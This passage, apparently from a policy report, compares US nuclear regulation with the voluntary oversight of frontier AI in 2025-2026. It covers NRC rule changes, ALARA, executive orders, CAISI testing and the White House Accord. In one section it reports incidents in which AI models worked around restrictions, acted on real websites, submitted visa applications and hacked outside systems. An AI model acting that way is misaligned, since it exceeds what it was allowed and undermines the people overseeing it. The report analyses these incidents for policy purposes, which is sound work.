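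American reactors have improved greatly since INPO began. In the early 1970s they produced less than half of their maximum possible output, and by 2010 they produced more than 90 percent, as they do today. Unplanned shutdowns also became rarer. Taylor and Wolak give INPO much of the credit, but they also cite changes at the NRC, fewer and larger operators, and stronger financial incentives, so INPO's own contribution is uncertain.

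Self-policing without a strong regulator has a worse record. Electric utilities once persuaded federal officials to rely on a voluntary plan for managing coal ash. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants and belonged to INPO.

### Reactors in competitive markets

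The best evidence that some deregulation leaves reactors as safe as before comes from the electricity market. Under the older system, state regulators set prices that covered a utility's costs and gave it a return on its investment, so an idle reactor cost its owner little. From the late 1990s many states introduced competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that depended on market prices. These companies lost money when a reactor was idle, roughly $1 million a day for a 1,000-megawatt reactor at the typical prices and running costs that Taylor and Wolak give for around 2011.

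*Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) found that reactors' operating performance rose by 10 percent with deregulation and the mergers that accompanied it, mainly because outages became shorter. The increase produced more than 40 billion extra kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, about as much as five large reactors produce. The outages could have been shorter because the new owners were skipping repairs.

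Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested for this using difference-in-differences. She compared the change in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same period at those they kept, so that nationwide trends would cancel out. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious NRC enforcement actions, and workers' radiation exposure. If anything, safety improved at the sold reactors, but the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare.

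The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of such studies and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The evidence that the sales made reactors safer is therefore weak, though there is no sign that they made reactors less safe. None of these studies can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly.

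The states had changed who owned the reactors and how the owners earned money, but the NRC's safety rules and its power to close plants still applied to every reactor. In a summary of her research, Hausman (2014) argues that this oversight was essential. She thinks the new owners took care because a safety problem could lead to a long and costly shutdown, an incentive that exists only if a strong regulator can close an unsafe plant. She warns that the result might not hold under weaker safety rules or at a plant that is about to close anyway.

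High electricity prices can also encourage a reactor's owner to take risks. Taylor and Wolak note that wholesale electricity in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011, when a reactor's running costs were about $15 per megawatt-hour. At that price a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns nearly $3 million an hour, so its owner has a strong reason to put off a repair until prices fall.

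## Nuclear power: what the rewriting of US rules changes

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025, targeting the NRC's safety rules, whereas some states had opened their electricity markets. He told the NRC to revise all of its regulations and guidance by 23 November 2026. He also ordered a review of the radiation standards and set deadlines for licensing decisions of 18 months for a new reactor and 12 months for keeping an existing one running. The goal was 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, up from about 100 in 2024.

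Trump's main evidence was the shortage of new reactors. The government authorized 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those it has authorized since then have entered commercial operation. The cost studies show that regulation was one of several causes, so faster licensing may not be enough to quadruple capacity. When reporters asked the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, whether the country was on track, he said only that the licensing routes would be ready when companies applied, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026).

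### What was final by the deadline

The NRC normally completes three to six rules a year, and each takes five to seven years. In May 2026 it had 33 under way. Nieh denied that his staff were rushing and said much of the technical groundwork was more than ten years old, but he conceded that some rules would be late. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 28 rules under the order. As of 1 September, the NRC planned to finish 15 of them in 2027, including those on radiation, environmental reviews, plant security and most of reactor licensing.

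The rules the NRC finished on time mostly concern procedure, such as fees, public records and hearings. The agency finalized its first major change to the reactor regulations under the order in late October 2026, a month before the deadline, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

| Change | Status in early December 2026 | Oversight function most affected |
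|---|---|---|
| Part 53, a new licensing route | Final, March 2026 | Setting standards |
| Mandatory hearings | Final, in force since May 2026 | Answering to the public |
| Contested hearings | Final, October 2026 | Answering to the public |
| Reuse of Energy and War Department approvals | Final, October 2026 | Checking claims |
| Narrower role for the expert panel | Issued in November 2026, not yet in force | Checking claims |
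| Licensing and siting overhaul | Proposed in July 2026, planned for February 2027 | Setting standards |
| Leaner inspections | Partly in that proposal, partly in NRC manuals | Obtaining information |
| End of the ALARA duty | Proposed in July 2026, planned for February 2027 | Setting standards |

These changes mostly affect how much the NRC's staff will know when they decide whether to shut down a plant as unsafe. The NRC keeps its power to do so under all of them.

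The NRC sped up before most of the new rules existed. By May 2026 it had issued the first construction permit in decades for a commercial advanced reactor, TerraPower's plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming. It had also renewed 18 operating licenses, one of them in under 12 months, its fastest review ever for a second renewal. Deadlines and pressure from managers can apparently shorten a review even when the safety rules stay the same.

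### New routes for new designs

The NRC's oldest licensing rules, known as Part 50, date from 1956 and were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water. A company with a different design had to request an exemption from each requirement that made no sense for it. Part 53 instead sets safety goals that any type of reactor can meet, and applicants show that their designs meet them by analyzing the likelihood and consequences of possible accidents. The NRC (2026) called Part 53 the first new licensing framework since 1989.

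Part 53 is hard to credit to Trump's order alone. Congress required it in a 2019 law, with a deadline at the end of 2027, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance leaves it out of its count of rules under the order. It is also one of the easier reforms to defend, because it reduces the need for exemption requests, which take time without making anyone safer. Its weakness is that it relies on estimates of accident risk, which are less reliable for new designs with little or no operating history. The NRC's reviewers must therefore be able to challenge a company's estimates, which takes more skill than checking a design against a list.

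A second route, Part 57, is meant for very small reactors that companies want to build in large numbers. Under the proposal, a design would qualify if it held no more than 10 metric tons of fuel and the estimated radiation dose at the edge of the surrounding exclusion area stayed within one rem (10 millisieverts). The NRC planned to finish this rule in January 2027.

The broadest proposal came in July 2026 and covers almost every stage of a plant's life. The NRC (2026) would let companies begin some site work once it accepted their application for review, and would focus its construction oversight on the systems most important to safety. Plants could choose a quality assurance standard closer to international practice, which might reduce the cost of the American weld and component records. Any type of reactor could have an emergency planning zone based on its own hazards instead of the usual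 ten miles. License renewals would last 40 years instead of 20, which Nieh said could eventually let a plant run for 100 years, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).

A smaller emergency zone makes sense for a reactor that holds a hundredth as much fuel as a conventional one. But if the accident analysis is wrong, the people just outside the zone will have no evacuation plan. The longer renewals are less risky than they sound, because inspections would continue and the NRC could still order repairs. They do remove one of the few occasions when a plant's owner has to publicly defend the condition of an aging reactor.

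### Fewer hearings and checks

American law requires the NRC to hold a hearing on every construction permit for a power reactor, even if nobody objects. After the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971, the AEC also required the official in charge of this hearing to judge the environmental review independently. The NRC dropped that requirement in April 2026 without inviting public comment, which the law doesn't require for procedural rules. The NRC (2026) argues in the rule that the court never demanded such findings, and that a hearing can now take place earlier, so that it no longer delays the license. When nobody contests a permit, the change matters little if the staff have done their work well, but if they haven't, there is one fewer person who might notice.

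Contested hearings, in which opponents challenge an application, matter more to the public. Newsroom America reported that under a rule the NRC finalized in October 2026, most of these hearings will take about a year and the simplest about six months. The rule may save only modest time if, as Cohen found, the staff's own doubts cause more delay than opponents' tactics.

The NRC has also reduced the public's other chances to comment. It now handles some license renewals with a short environmental assessment, which involves no public meeting or public comment on a draft, instead of a full impact statement. Nieh told reporters that people who wanted a say could use the contested hearing. But to get one, they must usually show early on that they have a specific legal or technical objection, which is much harder than writing a letter.

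Under a November 2026 rule, the NRC's independent expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, will concentrate on new kinds of reactor and other important safety issues. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant objections. A small committee can reasonably skip reviewing further copies of a familiar reactor. But deciding beforehand what is familiar is risky, because the valve that stuck at Three Mile Island was ordinary equipment in a licensed design.

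Trump's order also told the NRC to make its inspections of operating plants less burdensome. Most of the inspection program is in the agency's manuals, so the NRC can shorten inspections without writing a new rule. Inspectors look at only a sample of a plant's equipment, and a smaller sample misses more faults. If 5 percent of a plant's valves are faulty, an inspector who checks 20 at random has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of them, compared with 46 percent for an inspector who checks 12. The NRC can partly make up for this by inspecting the equipment whose failure would do the most damage, if it knows which equipment that is.

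### The Energy Department's reactors

On the day he signed the NRC order, Trump told the Energy Department to approve at least three test reactors outside its national laboratories, with the goal that they reach criticality by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th birthday. A reactor reaches criticality when its nuclear chain reaction sustains itself at a steady rate. The department can authorize test reactors like these without an NRC license.

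It met the target a few days early. The Department of Energy announced that a reactor by the start-up Antares was the first to go critical, at Idaho National Laboratory. Valar Atomics followed in June, and Deployable Energy's reactor, Unity, became the third at the start of July, according to the Department of Energy (2026). A fourth, by Aalo Atomics, went critical over the holiday weekend.

This was fast work for companies only a few years old. But the department described at least three of the four tests as "zero-power", meaning that the chain reaction made almost no heat. Such a test checks whether the designers correctly calculated how the core behaves. It reveals very little about cooling or how the materials will hold up after years of heat and radiation. Acharya and Tamborrino (2026) say in the headline of *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* that the hard part comes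 next.

The department also loosened its own safety rules for the program. NPR reported in January 2026 that officials had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the text, and shared the new rules with the companies but not with the public. According to NPR, the new rules reduced security and record-keeping requirements, weakened groundwater protection, and raised the radiation dose a worker could receive before the department had to investigate. The department replied that removing unnecessary rules would help innovation without endangering anyone. Some of the old text may have been repetitive, so the number of pages cut is weak evidence of how much protection was lost. Withholding the new rules from the public is harder to defend, because outside experts had no chance to point out mistakes before the companies started building.

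All this may not matter much for a tiny reactor at zero power, since its fuel has built up hardly any radioactive waste products. It matters more if the approval helps the company get a commercial license. Trump wanted the NRC to look only at risks that the Energy Department or the War Department (the former Defense Department) had not already dealt with. E&E News reported in July 2025 that an official from DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting initiative, had told NRC leaders to expect to rubber-stamp designs that those departments had tested.

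The rule that the NRC finalized in October is stricter than that. An applicant may use another department's tests and analyses as evidence, but it must show how they satisfy the NRC's requirements. According to the NRC, it must also account for any differences in design, site, hazards or safety assumptions. The rule could save a company from repeating a good experiment, but its value depends on how rigorously the NRC's reviewers question weak evidence. The Energy Department both promotes these reactors and judges their safety, as the AEC did before 1974.

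### Radiation limits and the ALARA duty

The most disputed proposal would remove the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), and not just below the legal limit. This duty has been part of American nuclear regulation since the 1970s and applies to anyone with an NRC license, including hospitals and universities. It is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe.

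A common estimate is that one rem adds about 5 fatal cancers for every 10,000 people exposed. Researchers can't observe such a small effect directly, because about 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, or 2,000 in a group of 10,000, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 40. They therefore estimate the risk at higher doses, mainly from survivors of the atomic bombs, and extrapolate in a straight line to lower doses.

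Trump's order called the model flawed and told the NRC to reconsider it, but the NRC kept it. In its proposal, the NRC says no alternative has enough scientific support, and cites an analysis which concluded that if a safe threshold exists, it is no higher than 1 rem. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) adds that the first results of two large studies of radiation workers also support a straight-line relationship between dose and risk for some cancers, even at low doses.

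The NRC would also keep the annual limits of 5 rem for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public. Workers with a measurable dose received an average of 0.16 rem, about 3 percent of their limit, according to *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024* (Brock, Hagemeyer and Holcomb, 2026). The table applies the estimate of 5 deaths per 10,000 people per rem to several doses.

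| Exposure | Dose per year | Years | Extra chance of a fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average worker with a measurable dose, 2024 | 0.16 rem | 40 | 0.3% |
| International recommendation for workers | 2 rem | 40 | 4% |
| US limit for workers | 5 rem | 40 | 10% |
| Current US threshold for releases from a plant | 0.01 rem | 70 | 0.04% |
| Proposed threshold for releases | 0.025 rem | 70 | 0.09% |
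| US limit for the public | 0.1 rem | 70 | 0.35% |

Hardly anyone receives 5 rem a year for a whole career, but the law would allow it if ALARA disappeared. The limits were set to allow some risk. When the NRC last revised them, in 1991, it set the worker limit so that the risk would be similar to the risk of death in other industries. ALARA has required operators to reduce doses below the limits.

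The NRC wants to replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which higher doses trigger specific duties. Its examples include safety training at 0.1 rem a year and individual monitoring at 0.5 rem, but *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) explains that those duties already exist. The next example is at 5 rem, which is the dose limit, so the examples add no new trigger in the range where ALARA has most of its effect. The NRC was still developing the details in July.

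A company could also leave out a protective measure that cost too much. The NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem avoided as an example of a reasonable cost. One person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, or half a rem to each of two people. Extra shielding that costs $100,000 and prevents 25 person-rem would be worth installing, because it costs $4,000 per person-rem. If it prevented only 10 person-rem, it would cost $10,000 per person-rem and the company could leave it out. Using the cancer estimate above, $5,200 per person-rem is equivalent to about $10 million per death prevented.

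With permission, some workers could receive up to 10 rem in one year, as long as they stayed under 25 rem over five years. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends no more than 10 rem over five years. The NRC once declined to adopt that lower limit partly because American workers were already well below it. It now proposes to remove ALARA, a rule that helped keep them there. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, thinks the United States may have to move towards the international limit if ALARA is removed.

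### Would doses rise?

Nieh compares ALARA to a 55-mph speed limit plus a rule to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable, which leaves drivers guessing whether that means 50 or 25. The NRC says companies are now expected under ALARA to use every available method of reducing a dose, however small the gain. Some companies spend far more than $5,200 per person-rem. Overprotection can also hurt people. Higley gives the example of a worker who wears a respirator and full protective suit to avoid a small dose, but risks heat stress because the job takes longer.

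Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, says in Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that she also prefers a fixed number to an argument about what is reasonable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that ALARA already allows companies to weigh costs, and that removing it takes away their incentive to keep up protective practices. He wants the NRC to improve the rule instead. The NRC answers that a clarification wouldn't last because the old habits would return. But it has set a dollar value per person-rem, and it could write that value into the definition of "reasonably achievable". This would give companies a fixed number while still requiring them to make worthwhile dose reductions.

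The industry says it would keep doses low anyway, and it has a financial reason to do so, because work in areas with more radiation is slower and needs more supervision. This is convincing for existing plants, which already have their shielding, procedures and trained staff, but less so for new ones, where Nieh expects the change to matter most. A designer who no longer has to justify thin shielding may use it to save money on every unit, and workers would then be exposed to more radiation for decades.

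The expected savings are small, at about $10.5 million a year for the industry, state regulators and the NRC combined, by the NRC's estimate. The agency values the harm from each person-rem at $5,200, so an increase of about 2,000 person-rem a year would cancel out the savings. That would be a rise of 30 percent from the 6,816 person-rem that Brock and colleagues counted in 2024. The average measurable dose would then be about 0.21 rem, still only 4 percent of the limit. Even if the NRC is right that doses will stay far below the limit, the rule could do more harm than good by the agency's own accounting. The savings estimate leaves out benefits that are hard to price, such as cheaper designs for new reactors, and the case for the change depends heavily on them.

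People who live near plants could also receive slightly more radiation. The proposal would raise the threshold for releases from 10 millirem a year, about the dose from a typical chest X-ray, to 25. A plant could ask for a higher threshold, up to the public limit of 100, if reducing its releases cost too much. The NRC calculates these doses for an imaginary person who lives at the plant's fence, so nearly everyone would receive less. The health physicist Amir Bahadori supports having a threshold, but points out that today's very low releases make it easy to rebut claims that nuclear plants make their neighbors ill. Even a harmless increase could lead people to trust the industry less.

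The NRC accepted comments until 31 August 2026. Some participants in its public meeting said the comment period was too short for such a large change, but the agency refused to extend it, according to ASNT (2026), the professional society for nondestructive testing.

### Who does the reviewing

Most of these reforms leave more to the judgment of the NRC's staff, and the agency has been losing people. The Financial Times reported that nearly 200 of about 2,800 staff had left between January and late summer 2025. Trump's order called for job cuts, but the NRC has created a separate office for advanced designs. In May 2026 Nieh said he was looking at higher pay for technical staff. That would help, but it is hard to replace an engineer with 20 years' experience studying how reactors fail within the time of an 18-month review.

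Political pressure on the commissioners has also increased. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, without giving a cause. A White House spokeswoman said that organizations work better when their leaders work toward the same goals. Since February 2025 the NRC has had to send its significant rules to the White House for review before publishing them. Independent agencies were previously exempt from this requirement.

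Former regulators see this as the most dangerous change. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC from 2012 to 2014, has argued that a regulator without independence from politics and industry puts the country at risk of an accident, and the Japanese inquiry into Fukushima supports her. Supporters of the order answer that voters elect a president to set priorities, and that an agency that faces no consequences for delay needs outside pressure. Both sides can cite the radiation proposal. The commissioners kept a scientific model that the president had called flawed, but gave up a duty that the NRC had defended as recently as 2021 by rejecting petitions to abolish it. Commissioners who can lose their jobs over a single vote have a strong reason to seek such compromises.

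Trump's order made it national policy to use emerging technologies to speed up the testing and approval of reactors. The NRC uses AI to sort public comments, according to Power Magazine. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory announced that it would use a Microsoft AI system to draft the engineering and safety reports that accompany a license application. People would then check the drafts. These reports run to thousands of pages, much of it copied from earlier documents, so using AI to draft them could bring real savings.

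In its radiation proposal, the NRC also cites international competition in AI as one reason for acting urgently. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published *Fission for Algorithms* in 2025. In it, Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf argue that governments are using the AI race to justify weaker nuclear standards, and that people who draft safety documents with AI misunderstand what the documents are for. Engineers discover problems while working out why a design is safe, and may miss them if they only read a fluent draft.

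AI has become much better since Guerra and Khlaaf wrote, and a strong model might now find errors that a tired reviewer would miss. But their point about the engineers still applies, because the company's staff have to understand the plant well enough to run it. A sensible compromise would be to let AI search old records, check calculations and look for contradictions, while a named engineer is responsible for each safety argument. The link between the rule changes and the AI race is weaker than the NRC suggests. Removing ALARA would save about $10 million a year across the industry, less than one percent of the cost of a large reactor, and would do little to get electricity to a data center sooner.

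## Artificial intelligence: US oversight by voluntary agreement

The only AI rule Trump had to repeal was Biden's reporting requirement, which he revoked on 20 January 2025, whereas the NRC had about seventy years of reactor rules to rewrite. No federal agency had ever set binding safety standards for frontier models or inspected the companies that built them. Since May 2026 the administration has been adding oversight through testing agreements, a government review of new models and an accord on outside audits. Companies can withdraw from any of these without legal penalty.

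### What Trump repealed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, mostly gave instructions to federal agencies. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying mainly to government. But Biden also used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report to the Commerce Department on any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. They had to describe the training, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and what their safety tests had found. Few if any models on the market in January 2025 had taken that much computing to train.

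The duty gave officials information but no power to act on it, so a developer whose tests went badly had to report the results but could still release the model. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, describes Biden's push for safety as voluntary, which is true of nearly all of it except these mandatory reports.

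Government testing of AI models was always voluntary. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a new institute at NIST test their major models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements had no provision for telling the public about the tests and didn't cover other frontier developers. The agreements outlasted Biden's order. In June 2025, the institute became CAISI.

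On 23 January 2025 Trump signed a replacement order. It required officials to undo anything done under Biden's order that hindered American dominance in AI, and to write a plan, which was published in July 2025 as the AI Action Plan. Most of the plan is about faster innovation, more data centers and power, and exports of American AI to allies. It also recommends that CAISI test frontier models for national security risks and that agencies support research on interpretability and control. These recommendations are for federal agencies, and the plan puts no safety duty on developers.

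### The attempt to override state laws

The states had more AI regulation to dismantle than the federal government did. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, follow them, and report serious incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025.

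The House voted in May 2025 to block states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December 2025, Trump tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.

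In March 2026 the White House returned to Congress with a proposed national framework for AI. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), it would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies. Congress has not enacted it.

A fair argument for a single national rule is that a developer sells the same model in every state and can't easily train a different one for each, so the strictest state may in effect regulate the whole country. This argument supports replacing state rules with a federal one, but not removing them without a replacement. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) joined Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and other groups in a letter asking senators for binding federal standards that states could add to (ARI, 2026).

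### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company said it was too dangerous to release to the public. In May, CAISI reached testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under these agreements, CAISI can test a model and tell the developer what it found, but the developer still decides whether to release it. *The Washington-Silicon Valley Accord* (2026), a blog post, therefore exaggerates when it calls CAISI a "federal gatekeeper".

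The White House was also drafting an executive order that asked developers for access to new models 90 days before release. After companies complained, Trump withdrew the draft on 21 May, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. He signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Trump's adviser David Sacks got the period cut to 30 days and kept the review voluntary when others in the discussions wanted it mandatory.

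The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a review in four steps:

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered.
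3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose these partners together. They would include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before criminals do.

The 30-day period comes before the trusted partners get the model, so the public would normally get it later still. News reports often described the period as a wait before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, and a developer could offer less.

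The order covers only hacking risks. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would qualify for review only if it were also good at hacking. CAISI's agreements cover more risks, so the two programs partly complement each other. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from safety, meaning how a model itself behaves, to security against outside threats. It notes that the order provided no new money.

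President Trump's executive order on AI says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a licensing requirement. This leaves Congress free to create one and doesn't take away powers that agencies have under other laws. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) therefore overstates the provision when it says the order "forbids" agencies to require licenses. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. The service's briefing doesn't say which legal power the administration used.

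The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for the classified tests and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. Publishing a hacking test could help attackers and let developers train their models to do well on it, so the federation proposes leaving the tests secret and having them checked by federally funded research centers that already have security clearances and take no money from AI developers. It also wants public criteria for choosing trusted partners, because they get a valuable head start over their competitors.

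The administration finished the details of the voluntary review at the start of August, but the official who confirmed this to CBS News would not describe the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House discussed the framework with companies the next day but had not published it by September. Keeping the framework secret is much harder to justify than keeping the tests secret, because outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping an agreement if they don't know its terms.

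### Incidents inside the companies

The June review examines models that companies are about to release, but several of the incidents that alarmed officials in the following months happened while companies were still developing or testing their models.

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by federal agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live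 internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These accounts are useful, but they come from the companies whose conduct is in question. ARI and its co-signers complained in September that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The New York Times reported later that month that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The NRC can send inspectors and require records after a reactor accident, but no federal agency has an equivalent duty to investigate AI incidents and publish its findings.

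The government's first response was an instruction without a clear legal basis. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The task force began by telling companies to report rogue behavior by their models and correct it immediately, although no federal statute requires developers to make such reports. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, attributed the instruction to an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications to the State Department. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quoted the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

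The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about mid-February 2027 to finish. It asked the president's council of science advisers to assess risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, risks from biology and other dual-use work, and risks from weak control of the models (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). This list is much wider than the June order's.

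### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, while OpenAI's pause was still in force, the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) also signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. The accord's name comes from an order Trump signed the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in official use. The White House announced the order in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

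Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing": technical controls on the models, an internal team to monitor safety, an external auditor, and a committee of independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The text creates no legal duties (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although it mentions possible future laws.

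The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed.

| Layer | Promise | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Technical controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
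| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The controls respond to the autumn's incidents. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". But a company could meet every deadline without making any model safer. It has to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves, so an auditor might confirm that a company meets a standard that is too low.

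Nuclear self-policing worked better than this accord probably will, because the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations judges every plant on the same scale, with inspectors from outside the utility. Under the accord, each AI company hires its own auditor, and nothing announced so far gives the six audits a common scale. Auditors who want to be hired again also have a reason to be lenient.

The two industries also compete differently. In 1979 American electric utilities mostly had separate territories, so an executive could share a safety lesson without losing customers. AI developers sell to the same customers, and one that explains how its model escaped its restrictions might reveal a good deal to rivals about how it trains its models. A developer that slows down for safety can also lose its lead within months. AI companies may share the nuclear executives' fear that one company's disaster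 would hurt them all, and the accord's reference to future laws may strengthen that fear a little.

The accord also lacks the backing of a regulator like the NRC. The nuclear institute needed the NRC's shutdown order at Peach Bottom. The closest equivalent for the accord is the FTC, which can sue companies for deceiving the public and has done so over broken privacy promises. It might also sue over a false statement about an audit, but nobody has tested this for the accord. An ordinary failure to reduce a risk would be harder to challenge as deception.

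The accord's speed is a fair point in its favor. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while Congress had been discussing frontier AI for years without passing a law. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", which is the better description because the accord's value depends on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish.

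### Which oversight functions exist

The table applies the six functions of safety oversight to frontier AI as of early December 2026. It leaves out general laws, such as those on fraud and product liability, and uses California as the example of state law.

| Function | Federal law | Promise or agreement | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | None | Companies' own minimum standards, due in January 2027 | Developers must follow their own published plans |
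| Obtaining information | None | Access to models for CAISI and, for hacking, security agencies | Published safety plans |
| Checking claims | None | Government tests; company-paid auditors, due by the end of December | No required audit |
| Requiring changes or a stop | No general power, though the administration has made one company suspend access | The company's own board | Fines for violations, but no power to block a release |
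| Learning from incidents | None | Reports to the task force | Reports of serious incidents to a state office |
| Answering to the public | None | Little, since the review's terms are secret | Published plans and summaries of incidents |

Checking has improved the most since early 2025. Several large developers now let government specialists test their models, who can find dangerous abilities that a company missed or played down. CAISI could do more of this testing if Congress granted the larger budget the president requested for 2027.

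Standard-setting is the weakest function, because everyone who does it has either a conflict of interest or a narrow task. The companies write their own standards, California requires them to follow what they wrote, and the NSA's threshold concerns hacking and is used only to select models for review. If a tester finds that a model can help an amateur with part of a biological weapon, there is no agreed level of help above which the model should not be released.

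The power to stop a release is less clear than the table shows. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval for each release would "in effect" formalize the administration's current approach. If they are right, the voluntary system already works partly as an unwritten license. That might prevent some harm, but it would also have many of the faults critics see in licensing. A company would not know what it had to prove or how long an answer would take, and the public would not know whether officials had treated a political ally more gently than a critic.

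### Bills in Congress

Some developers have asked Congress for a law, though they disagree with their critics about how strict it should be. In June OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

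House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

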